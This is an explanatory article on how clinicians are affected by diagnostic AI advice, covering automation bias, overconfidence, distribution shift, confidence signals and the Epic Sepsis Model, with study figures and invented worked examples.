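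Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. The researchers offered half of the physicians the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician describes these errors as clinically significant. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

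The physicians who were offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who were offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

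The trial randomly assigned which advice each physician received, so the planted errors are by far the best explanation for the gap. Wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course, but the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because no untrained physicians took part.

The average gap probably understates the gap on the three cases with flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Scores in the flawed-advice group also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7, as one would expect if the physicians did well on some cases and badly on others. And only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

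However, the gap may reflect more than the harm done by the wrong advice. In the trial described in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?*, both groups received the model's advice, and no group worked without it. Physicians offered error-free advice may have scored higher than they would have alone, in which case the gap also includes the help that the other group missed.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 physicians would diagnose a case correctly on their own. With correct advice, 60% of the other 40 adopt it, so 84 are correct. With wrong advice, 20% of the 60 give up their correct answer, so 48 are correct. The gap is 36 physicians, but the wrong advice misled only 12 of them. The other 24 would have been wrong on their own but right with correct advice. If the tool were wrong in half of such cases, an average of 66 physicians would be correct, still more than the 60 who would be correct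 without it.

The trial's results don't show whether its physicians were in a similar position. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a tool would need a trial that included a group without advice and used an error rate closer to the tool's real one. Putting errors in half the cases is useful in an experiment, but it makes the results a poor guide to practice.

Some of the gap may even come from under-reliance, because a physician who spotted one planted error might then have distrusted the sound advice too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which trust fell significantly after users saw a tool make mistakes, even when its performance stayed within expected bounds. Separating these effects would require recording each physician's judgement before showing the advice. The same group has since run a second trial to test ways of reducing automation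 bias (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

### Two studies of pathologists

In the tumour-cell experiment, the AI made real errors. The researchers had trained it on one set of breast cancer images and used it on images from three sets, including one of bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest.

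Rosbach and colleagues collected 560 AI-assisted estimates. In 67 of them, the expert had moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, which matters for treatment. Of these moves, 38 were from right to wrong, which gives the 7% automation bias rate, and 29 were from wrong to right. Judged by the threshold alone, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

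Half of the estimates had a 10-second countdown. Automation bias occurred equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. In those cases, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and such widely varying errors, the difference could be due to chance.

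Their separate analysis of anchoring used the size of every estimate, whether or not it crossed the threshold. They fitted an equation in which the final estimate depends on the expert's own first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

On this measure the AI counted for nearly as much as the expert. Its weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. This difference is better evidence that time pressure increases reliance than the 19 cases are. The weight was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so the experts could partly discount bad advice.

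These weights may overstate the AI's influence. Suppose the true figure is 25%, and an expert first says 40%. Two weeks later, the expert looks again and would have said 30% without help, but now sees an AI estimate of 27%. The equation counts the improvement as the AI's influence. The same effect probably exaggerates the contrast between good and bad advice, because the "good advice" cases are by definition those where the expert's first estimate was further off.

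Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much lower rate of harm in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the tool, and all eight improved.

The tool's output was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of them. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the tool. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the tool but gave its wrong diagnosis when using it. A strict count of harm from adopting wrong output includes only these 12, or 0.2% of all assisted readings.

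In another 20 readings, the pathologist went from right to wrong even though the tool was correct, presumably because people are not perfectly consistent from one month to the next. That was about 0.5% of the 4,347 readings where both the pathologist and the tool had been right. When the pathologist had been right and the tool was wrong, the pathologist switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 34 readings, or about 35%. Inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, although the tool's errors did fall on harder cases, where people are less consistent.

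### Why the figures differ so much

The table covers the three studies that compared clinicians' answers with and without advice. Each row shows the correct answers that clinicians changed to follow wrong advice, as a share of three different totals.

| Study | Correct answers given up | Share of all assisted answers | Share of answers with wrong advice | Share of answers with wrong advice where the clinician had been right |
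|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 12 | 0.2% | 10% | 35% |
| Küper and colleagues | 82 | 1.5% | 7% | 14% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 | 7% | not reported | not reported |

The lung pathologists look safest in the column for all assisted answers (0.2%) but most suggestible in the last column (35%). The 35% is based on only 34 readings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 50%. Even so, comparing the 0.2% with the dermatologists' 14% would give the wrong idea of which group resisted bad advice better.

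The share of all assisted answers is the product of three separate probabilities:

harm per assisted answer = P(advice wrong) × P(clinician right alone, when advice is wrong) × P(clinician switches, when both are true)

For the lung pathologists this is 0.023 × 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.002. For the dermatologists it is 0.21 × 0.51 × 0.14, or about 0.015. The lung figure is low mainly because the tool was rarely wrong. If it had been wrong as often as the dermatologists' AI and the other two terms had stayed the same, the harm would have been about 2% of readings, about nine times as much.

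The middle term depends on which cases the tool gets wrong. Working without the tool, the lung pathologists had been wrong in 86 (72%) of the 120 readings where the tool was wrong, compared with 17% of readings overall, so they had few correct answers to give up. Küper and colleagues inserted errors at random, and the dermatologists had been right on their own in about half of those cases.

A low figure for strict harm is only partly reassuring. In the lung study, pathologists who had been wrong alone and then saw a wrong output corrected themselves in 4 of 86 readings. The tool did not cause the original errors, but its agreement may have made the pathologists less likely to reconsider or ask a colleague.

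According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, making clinicians less able to detect failures. If so, experiments that plant many errors may make participants more alert than they would be with a reliable tool, and clinicians could perform better in these experiments than on a ward.

The task and the people also matter. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. The paper suggests that short primary care cases may differ from the images that Küper's specialists judged. Its results also show that asking clinicians whether they trust a tool is a poor way to measure whether they follow its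 advice.

Earlier work shows a similar spread. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues proposed counting the cases in which someone abandons a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, as Rosbach and colleagues later did. In the studies the review covered, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

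| Radiologists | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As in the Qazi trial, the comparison is with correct advice, so the 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists partly reflects the loss of help from correct advice. BI-RADS also has several neighbouring categories, and a reader unsure between two of them could easily take the suggested one. The experiment shows that advice from what radiologists believe is a good AI can strongly influence them, but the size of the fall is not an estimate of error rates in screening.

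Showing clinicians the reasons for a tool's advice may not stop them from following it when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2023 randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from systematically biased models. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. An explanation helps only if the clinician can tell whether it is sound, which may be as hard as judging the diagnosis.

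There is less evidence from real patients. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The acceptance rate is within the range found in the experiments.

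### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also reject advice that would have corrected them, and in these studies they did so far more often than they followed wrong advice. In the dermatology experiment, Küper and colleagues counted 1,245 answers in which dermatologists stayed wrong despite correct advice, and 82 in which wrong advice led them to change a correct answer. In the lung study the numbers were 324 and 12. The lung pathologists adopted correct advice for 473 of the 797 answers it could have corrected, or 59%. They were 91.7% accurate with the tool, while the tool alone was 97.7% accurate.

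Under-reliance is easy to miss because the clinician's error looks the same as it would have without the tool. An investigator might find the correct advice in the log, but nobody will blame the tool for the error. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial often did not follow sound advice.

Making clinicians more sceptical can also lead them to reject correct advice. Suppose a warning label had persuaded the lung pathologists to keep all their own correct answers when the tool was wrong, which would have saved 12 diagnoses. Each percentage-point drop in the adoption rate would have lost about 8, so the label would have done more harm than good if it had lowered the rate by more than 1.5 points. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not, and it holds only while the tool is right about 98% of the time. If a tool were wrong half the time, scepticism would help much more.

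The better aim is for clinicians to distinguish good advice from bad. A rough test is to compare how often they switch to correct advice with how often they switch to wrong advice. The lung pathologists switched to correct advice in 59% of the cases where they could, and to wrong advice in 35%, so they could partly tell the difference. The dermatologists switched to correct advice in 10% and to wrong advice in 14%, which suggests they could barely tell the difference, although the scoring bands distort the comparison. Measured by weight of advice, they moved slightly more towards correct ratings than towards wrong ones.

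### Experience, workload and the order of advice

Experienced clinicians are harder to influence, but wrong advice still makes them less accurate. In Dratsch's experiment, accuracy fell by 37 points even among the very experienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 among students.

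Less experienced clinicians also have more to gain. In the lung study, junior pathologists improved by 12.5 points with AI and senior ones by 4.4. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* concludes from earlier research that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and are most at risk from incorrect ones. Restricting a tool to senior staff would therefore protect the people most likely to be misled, but would also deny them help when the tool is right.

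Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists were more likely to keep their own correct answers but also less likely to adopt correct advice, though both effects were small. Accuracy rose by about one point both for dermatologists with up to five years' experience and for those with more.

Part of the reason may be that newer staff feel exposed. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* reports interviews with people who use AI to look for melanoma. Some newer melanographers, who photograph and assess skin lesions, said they regularly relied on the AI because they were anxious about missing a cancer.

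The evidence on workload is weaker. In the tumour-cell experiment, reliance rose modestly under a 10-second countdown, but pressure in a hospital usually comes from a long queue of cases, interruptions and fatigue. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some earlier studies outside medicine and reduced it in others.

More time to check would not necessarily stop clinicians from following wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people who check less make more errors of commission, but that some participants followed wrong advice even after opening the information that contradicted it. When the paper was written, training about automation bias, prompts to verify and deliberate exposure to failures had all achieved little.

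An obvious safeguard is to ask clinicians to decide before they see the advice, as some of the experienced clinicians in the melanoma interviews already do. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (also summarised in *AI Consilium*) compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Clinicians diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The results do not show which order protects better against wrong advice.

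Comparing studies suggests, though only weakly, that clinicians may be less likely to follow wrong advice if they decide before seeing it. The dermatologists, who committed themselves first, rarely gave up a correct answer, while Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion from the start and often followed it. But the two experiments also differed in task, scoring and the trust that participants had built up. Deciding first may also make clinicians less likely to accept correct advice, since those dermatologists took only 10% of their chances to adopt it. It would at least leave a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the output, which a reviewer otherwise has to reconstruct.

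## How do the three failures combine into one error?

The harm from wrong advice is the product of how often the tool is wrong, how often the clinician would have been right alone, and how often the clinician then switches to the tool's answer. Distribution shift raises the tool's error rate. The tool's overconfidence makes wrong advice look reliable, and over-reliance makes clinicians follow advice that looks reliable, so both make switching more likely. Because these rates multiply, failures that are each minor can combine to cause a lot of harm.

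### Eight combinations in an invented example

Suppose a tool reads scans for a disease, and 1,000 patients who have the disease come through a clinic. When the tool misses the disease, it tells the clinician that the scan is clear. Some of these false all-clears look certain and others look doubtful. A patient counts as harmed if the clinician would have found the disease alone but misses it after seeing the tool's advice:

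harms = 1,000 × miss rate × 0.8 × chance of yielding

The 0.8 is the chance that the clinician would have been right unaided. The chance of yielding depends on how the advice looks:

chance of yielding = (share of misses that look certain × yielding to certain-looking advice) + (share that look doubtful × yielding to doubtful-looking advice)

The numbers here are invented. Shift raises the miss rate from 10% to 25%. Overconfidence raises the share of misses that look certain from 20% to 80%. Anchoring, used here to mean over-reliance in general, makes clinicians yield to certain-looking advice 60% of the time instead of 10%. They yield to doubtful-looking advice 10% of the time with or without these failures.

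| Failures present | Misses by the tool | Chance of yielding | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 8 |
| Shift | 250 | 10% | 20 |
| Overconfidence | 100 | 10% | 8 |
| Anchoring | 100 | 20% | 16 |
| Shift and overconfidence | 250 | 10% | 20 |
| Shift and anchoring | 250 | 20% | 40 |
| Overconfidence and anchoring | 100 | 50% | 40 |
| All three | 250 | 50% | 100 |

In the last row, the tool misses 250 patients, and the clinician would have caught 200 of them. Of those 200 false all-clears, 160 look certain and the clinician accepts 96. The other 40 look doubtful and the clinician accepts 4.

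### Why the total exceeds the sum

Shift alone adds 12 harms to the original 8, anchoring alone adds 8, and overconfidence alone adds none. Those increases sum to 20, but all three failures together add 92.

Shift alone multiplies the harm by 2.5 and anchoring alone doubles it, so together they multiply it by 5, from 8 to 40. Overconfidence accounts for the rest of the increase, from 40 to 100. It has no effect alone because clinicians without anchoring yield 10% of the time, however certain the advice looks. Anchoring alone has a limited effect because few of the tool's misses look certain. When most misses look certain and clinicians defer to certainty, the chance of yielding rises fivefold.

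A hospital that tried an overconfident tool with sceptical staff would therefore find no extra harm, and could wrongly conclude that calibration doesn't matter. Correcting any one of the three failures would prevent at least 60 of the 100 harms. The harms prevented by each correction overlap, which makes it hard to divide the 92 extra harms among the causes.

The result depends most on how much more often anchored clinicians yield to advice that looks certain (60%) than to advice that looks doubtful (10%). If they yielded to certain-looking advice only 30% of the time, the three failures together would harm 52 patients instead of 100. If they yielded equally often to both kinds, overconfidence would make no difference.

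The example also assumes each failure can occur without the others. In practice, a model often makes more mistakes on unfamiliar patients without becoming less confident, so shift can cause overconfidence. In a clinic with anchored clinicians, harms might then rise directly from 16 to 100, skipping the row with 40.

The 0.8 is probably too high. Pathologists working alone were right on only 28% of the cases that the lung pathology tool in the study by Guo and colleagues got wrong. Using 0.28 throughout would cut the last row from 100 to 35 and the first from 8 to about 3, leaving the ratio unchanged. But shift could also make cases harder for the clinician. If it lowered the 0.8 to 0.5, the last row would be about 63. The tool would be responsible for fewer harms only because clinicians would have missed more of these patients without it.

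Clinicians may not account for this overlap between their own errors and the tool's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent. If a poor image misleads both, the radiologist may take the tool's agreement as independent confirmation. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight overall, which would make them less likely to yield to it.

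The example also leaves out the tool's benefits. Clinicians working alone would miss 200 of the 1,000 patients, and the tool could help them find many of those.

### Do people yield more to advice that looks certain?

The cleanest test used people without medical training. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 participants to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

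Participants followed wrong advice 28.2% of the time with the well-calibrated AI and 41.3% of the time with the overconfident one. The two AIs were equally accurate, so the difference came from the confidence they displayed. The overconfident AI also improved participants' accuracy less, by 7.2 percentage points compared with 11.9. Only 26% of the participants who used it noticed that it was overconfident.

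This is good evidence for the direction of the effect in the invented example, where overconfidence raises the rate at which anchored clinicians yield from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5. In the experiment, it raised the rate by a factor of about 1.5, but the AI overstated its accuracy by only 10 points.

A second experiment gave another 126 people feedback on each practice answer and told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI now recognised its overconfidence, and they followed wrong advice less often. They also rejected more correct advice, so their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

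People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence under favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. Those given the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first 10 of 50 trials and 19% in the last 10. But they found out immediately after each trial whether the AI had been right, while a doctor who accepts a false all-clear may find out months later or never. Even a doctor who has learned how far to discount a tool's confidence would have to learn it again after a distribution shift.

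The clinical evidence is weaker. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right 81% of the time. When the AI displayed a confidence score below 90%, clinicians' agreement with it was about 0.19 points lower on a five-point scale than when it displayed no score, and they took longer to decide. When the score was 90% or more, agreement was about 0.11 points higher than with no score, but this difference was not statistically significant.

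If that pattern is real, overconfidence may cause harm mainly by removing the low scores that would have made a clinician hesitate. However, the researchers did not assign the AI's confidence at random. It varied with the image, so low confidence may simply have marked the harder images. The condition without confidence scores also always came before the conditions with scores. The paper attributes a 1.5-point fall in accuracy to over-reliance on high confidence, but the estimated fall with low confidence was larger (8.7 points) and reportedly not significant. These figures are too odd to support a conclusion about harm.

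Showing clinicians the model's uncertainty does not always stop them from accepting wrong advice. In a small user study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw blood cell images with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. This suggests that clinicians could yield to doubtful-looking advice much more often than the invented 10%, although some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, and some experts might have made the same mistake alone. If anchored clinicians yielded to doubtful-looking advice 40% of the time, adding overconfidence to shift and anchoring would raise the harms from 88 to 112, an increase of 24 instead of 60.

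Clinicians' confidence in their own judgment also matters. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that people rarely reached the correct final decision when neither their confidence nor the AI's matched whether each was right. The invented example gives every clinician the same chance of yielding, but a doctor who doubts their own correct diagnosis is probably easier to sway.

A language model's assured prose may also make clinicians less careful, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

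### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

A citation can make advice look reliable even when the advice states no probability. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

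On average, CORA helped physicians, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA's errors account for 17 of those 23 changes. In the other 6, the physician and CORA had both been right, but the physician still switched to a wrong answer.

When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician's response depended heavily on whether at least one citation seemed to support CORA. The average does not show this difference.

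| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |

Physicians therefore yielded to wrong advice 8% of the time when it looked unsupported and 65% of the time when it looked supported. These rates are close to the invented 10% and 60%, so a gap that large is at least plausible among real physicians.

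The harmful side of the comparison rests on only 48 decisions, so the true retention rate with apparent support could be from about 17% to 53%, although even the top of that range is far below 92%. More seriously, the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and someone who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined both to find a citation convincing and to switch. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, and so easier to find support for. The study shows that perceived support is associated with yielding, but it cannot show how much yielding the citations caused.

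Removing citations would not obviously help. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supportive citation and on 65.8% of the others, so perceived support was a useful guide to its accuracy. Physicians were sensible to consider that support, though it misled them in the minority of cases where a seemingly supported answer was wrong.

That minority could grow after a shift. If a guideline changes a recommended treatment but the tool's library still holds the old version, CORA could cite a passage that fully supports an answer that is wrong for the patient. A physician who checked the citation carefully would not find the error.

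Other kinds of supporting evidence have had smaller effects when the AI's advice was wrong. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an experiment that compared local explanations, which point to features of the particular image, with global ones, which describe how the AI works in general. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Local explanations mostly made good advice more persuasive, and wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy with either kind.

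### Confidence signals, and what a shift could do to them

If misplaced certainty causes clinicians to make errors, a better signal of doubt should help. Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in their 2026 trial of 72 physicians. As in their earlier trial, physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases, and the advice for three of them contained planted errors. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1.

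Half of the physicians saw the advice alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. According to the trial's registry entry, the rating was the average confidence in the recommendation across three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

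Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Random assignment makes this reasonably good evidence that the signals helped, though the benefit could be small. Because the same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, the trial cannot show which one helped.

The planted errors may have been easier to detect than the errors that would occur in a clinic. The researchers had altered the advice, so three capable models had a fair chance of recognising that something was wrong. When a language model makes an error of its own, the same model may well rate that error highly, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters. Qazi and colleagues averaged across several models to reduce the effect of one model's miscalibration, which works best when the models make different mistakes.

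A shift could cause all three models to make the same error. If a drug warning appeared last month and the models learned from older material, they could all endorse the old prescription. With ratings of 97%, 95% and 96% and a usual accuracy of 90%, the light would be orange. The displayed accuracy would not help either, because it is measured on standard test questions and would stay at 90% even if the model did much worse on the clinic's current patients.

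In the invented example, 100 patients come to harm when all three failures are present. A reliable signal that cut the share of misses that look certain from 80% to 20% would reduce this to 40. If a later shift made the signal fail and the share returned to 80%, the number harmed would go back to 100. But clinicians might have learned to trust the signal during the months when it was reliable. If they now yielded to 80% of advice that looked certain, 132 patients would be harmed, more than if the clinic had never introduced the signal.

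The trial did not test its signal after a shift. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) show how a correction to a model's confidence can backfire in a new hospital system. They trained two chest X-ray classifiers on one system's images and tested them on another's. The classifiers looked for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Their AUROC fell by 7 to 13 points on a 100-point scale.

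The researchers had also adjusted the models' confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each prediction by a number T:

adjusted log-odds = original log-odds ÷ T

A T above 1 makes predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. On 202 images from the original system, both models seemed underconfident, so the best values of T were between 0.75 and 0.82. A T of 0.75 turns a stated 80% into about 86%. In the new system, this adjustment did not consistently reduce calibration error, and it raised the average confidence of wrong predictions in all four combinations of model and condition. For one model's errors on pleural effusion, average confidence rose from 72% to 76%.

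All four would have moved the same way under any T below 1, because such a T makes every prediction more extreme, whether right or wrong. The choice of T was also based on few images. Still, a correction that suits one hospital can make errors look more certain at another.

The same study shows how a shift can make wrong advice look well founded. One classifier had learned to focus on the upper right of the lungs when detecting pneumothorax. Heat maps of the image areas behind its predictions highlighted that region in 15 of 18 confident correct detections, and the pattern looked the same in all 8 confident false alarms. A radiologist could not have used the heat maps to tell the correct detections from the false alarms.

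### Experiments that combine unfamiliar cases with reliance

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to testing all three failures at once. The 600 participants, recruited online, each labeled 16 everyday photographs. Twelve of these were corrupted with effects such as blur, snow or frost, which made the model less accurate and its confidence scores less reliable. One group worked without advice, and another saw the model's top suggestion with its confidence score.

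Over all the images, suggestions raised accuracy from 41% to 63%. On the hard corrupted images, they lowered it.

| Hard corrupted images | Suggestions that were right | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0 of 10 | 23.6% | 16.9% |
| Set B | 1 of 10 | 52.2% | 40.9% |

The suggestions reduced the number of correct answers people gave by between a fifth and a third. The evidence is stronger for set B, because the uncertainty ranges for set A overlap slightly. Set A also supports the doubt about the invented 0.8, since people working alone got fewer than a quarter of its images right.

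A third group saw a longer list of possible labels, which the software extended when it was less certain. This group labeled 45.1% of the hard corrupted images correctly in set A and 51.1% in set B, so the lists avoided most of the harm that single suggestions caused. But the lists averaged 30 labels in set A and 91 in set B, and a doctor is unlikely to welcome 91 possible diagnoses.

This experiment still cannot fill in the eight rows of the invented example. The corruption changed accuracy and calibration together, so no group saw unfamiliar images with a single suggestion and a trustworthy confidence score. The researchers observed how much people relied on the suggestions but did not try to change it. They also classed images as hard by how badly the model did on them, so it is unsurprising that following the model led to errors on those images.

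*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared people assisted by an AI with the AI alone, on familiar and unfamiliar cases outside medicine. The AI alone did better on familiar cases. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, but the assisted people still did not outperform the AI. The gap may have narrowed because people contributed more on those cases, or only because the AI did worse. Either way, the results give little reason to expect human oversight to compensate fully for a shift to unfamiliar cases.

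The nearest equivalent among clinicians is Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with systematically biased models. Clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, which was not a significant increase, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The bias the researchers built in resembles a shift in one respect, because the errors follow a pattern. But this comparison varied the explanations, not how certain the advice appeared.

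No experiment with clinicians appears to have varied all three failures separately. Such an experiment would need eight groups, one for each combination of failures present or absent. Researchers could use familiar or unfamiliar cases, show calibrated or inflated confidence, and let clinicians see the advice immediately or only after committing to an answer. Changing when clinicians see the advice would vary over-reliance only if deciding first does reduce it.

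Much of the difficulty is the number of participants needed. A simple trial compares two halves of its participants. Testing whether three failures together do more harm than their separate and paired effects would predict requires comparing eight smaller groups, and the random errors in all eight add up. Measuring a three-way effect as precisely as a simple difference therefore takes about 16 times as many people, so matching the precision of the 72-physician trial would take about 1,150 physicians. Having each physician work under several conditions would reduce that number, but a physician who had seen inflated confidence in one case might be warier in the next.

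## How does one failure hide another?

Masking occurs when one failure changes the evidence that would have revealed another. A model can get worse while its monitoring figures improve, or seem to get worse because it is preventing harm. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented case. Researchers have tested it repeatedly and found that its apparent accuracy depends heavily on what clinicians were doing at the time.

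### The 2021 validation at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model's original version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and the researchers judged both its ranking and its calibration poor. At an alert threshold of 6 out of 100, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

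Most of the 843 correct alerts were for patients whom clinicians treated with antibiotics on time anyway. Only 183 were for patients whose antibiotics were late, the group an alert could have helped most. That is about one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A later study by Cull and colleagues, which also used diagnosis codes, put the AUROC at 0.83.

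University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A low AUROC at one hospital could therefore be due to its patients, its definition of sepsis or a weak model, and the AUROC alone is not enough to tell which.

### What the alert counts of April 2020 can show

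Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues later cited the episode as an example of distribution shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* by counting alerts in four health systems. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the dates to each system's first COVID-19 case.

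| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. Between the first and last rows of the table, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

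The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, but this is weaker evidence of a failing model than it looks, because hospitals were cancelling planned surgery, which removed many fairly healthy patients from the total. In the first week after the first case, the share rose from 9% to 11% even though the number of alerts fell slightly. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have covered 14% of those who remained.

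Sicker patients, but not cancelled surgery, could explain the 410 extra alerts a day. More than a quarter of people hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care, so a score that responds to abnormal vital signs would probably rise for many of them. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so they could not tell how many of the new alerts were wrong.

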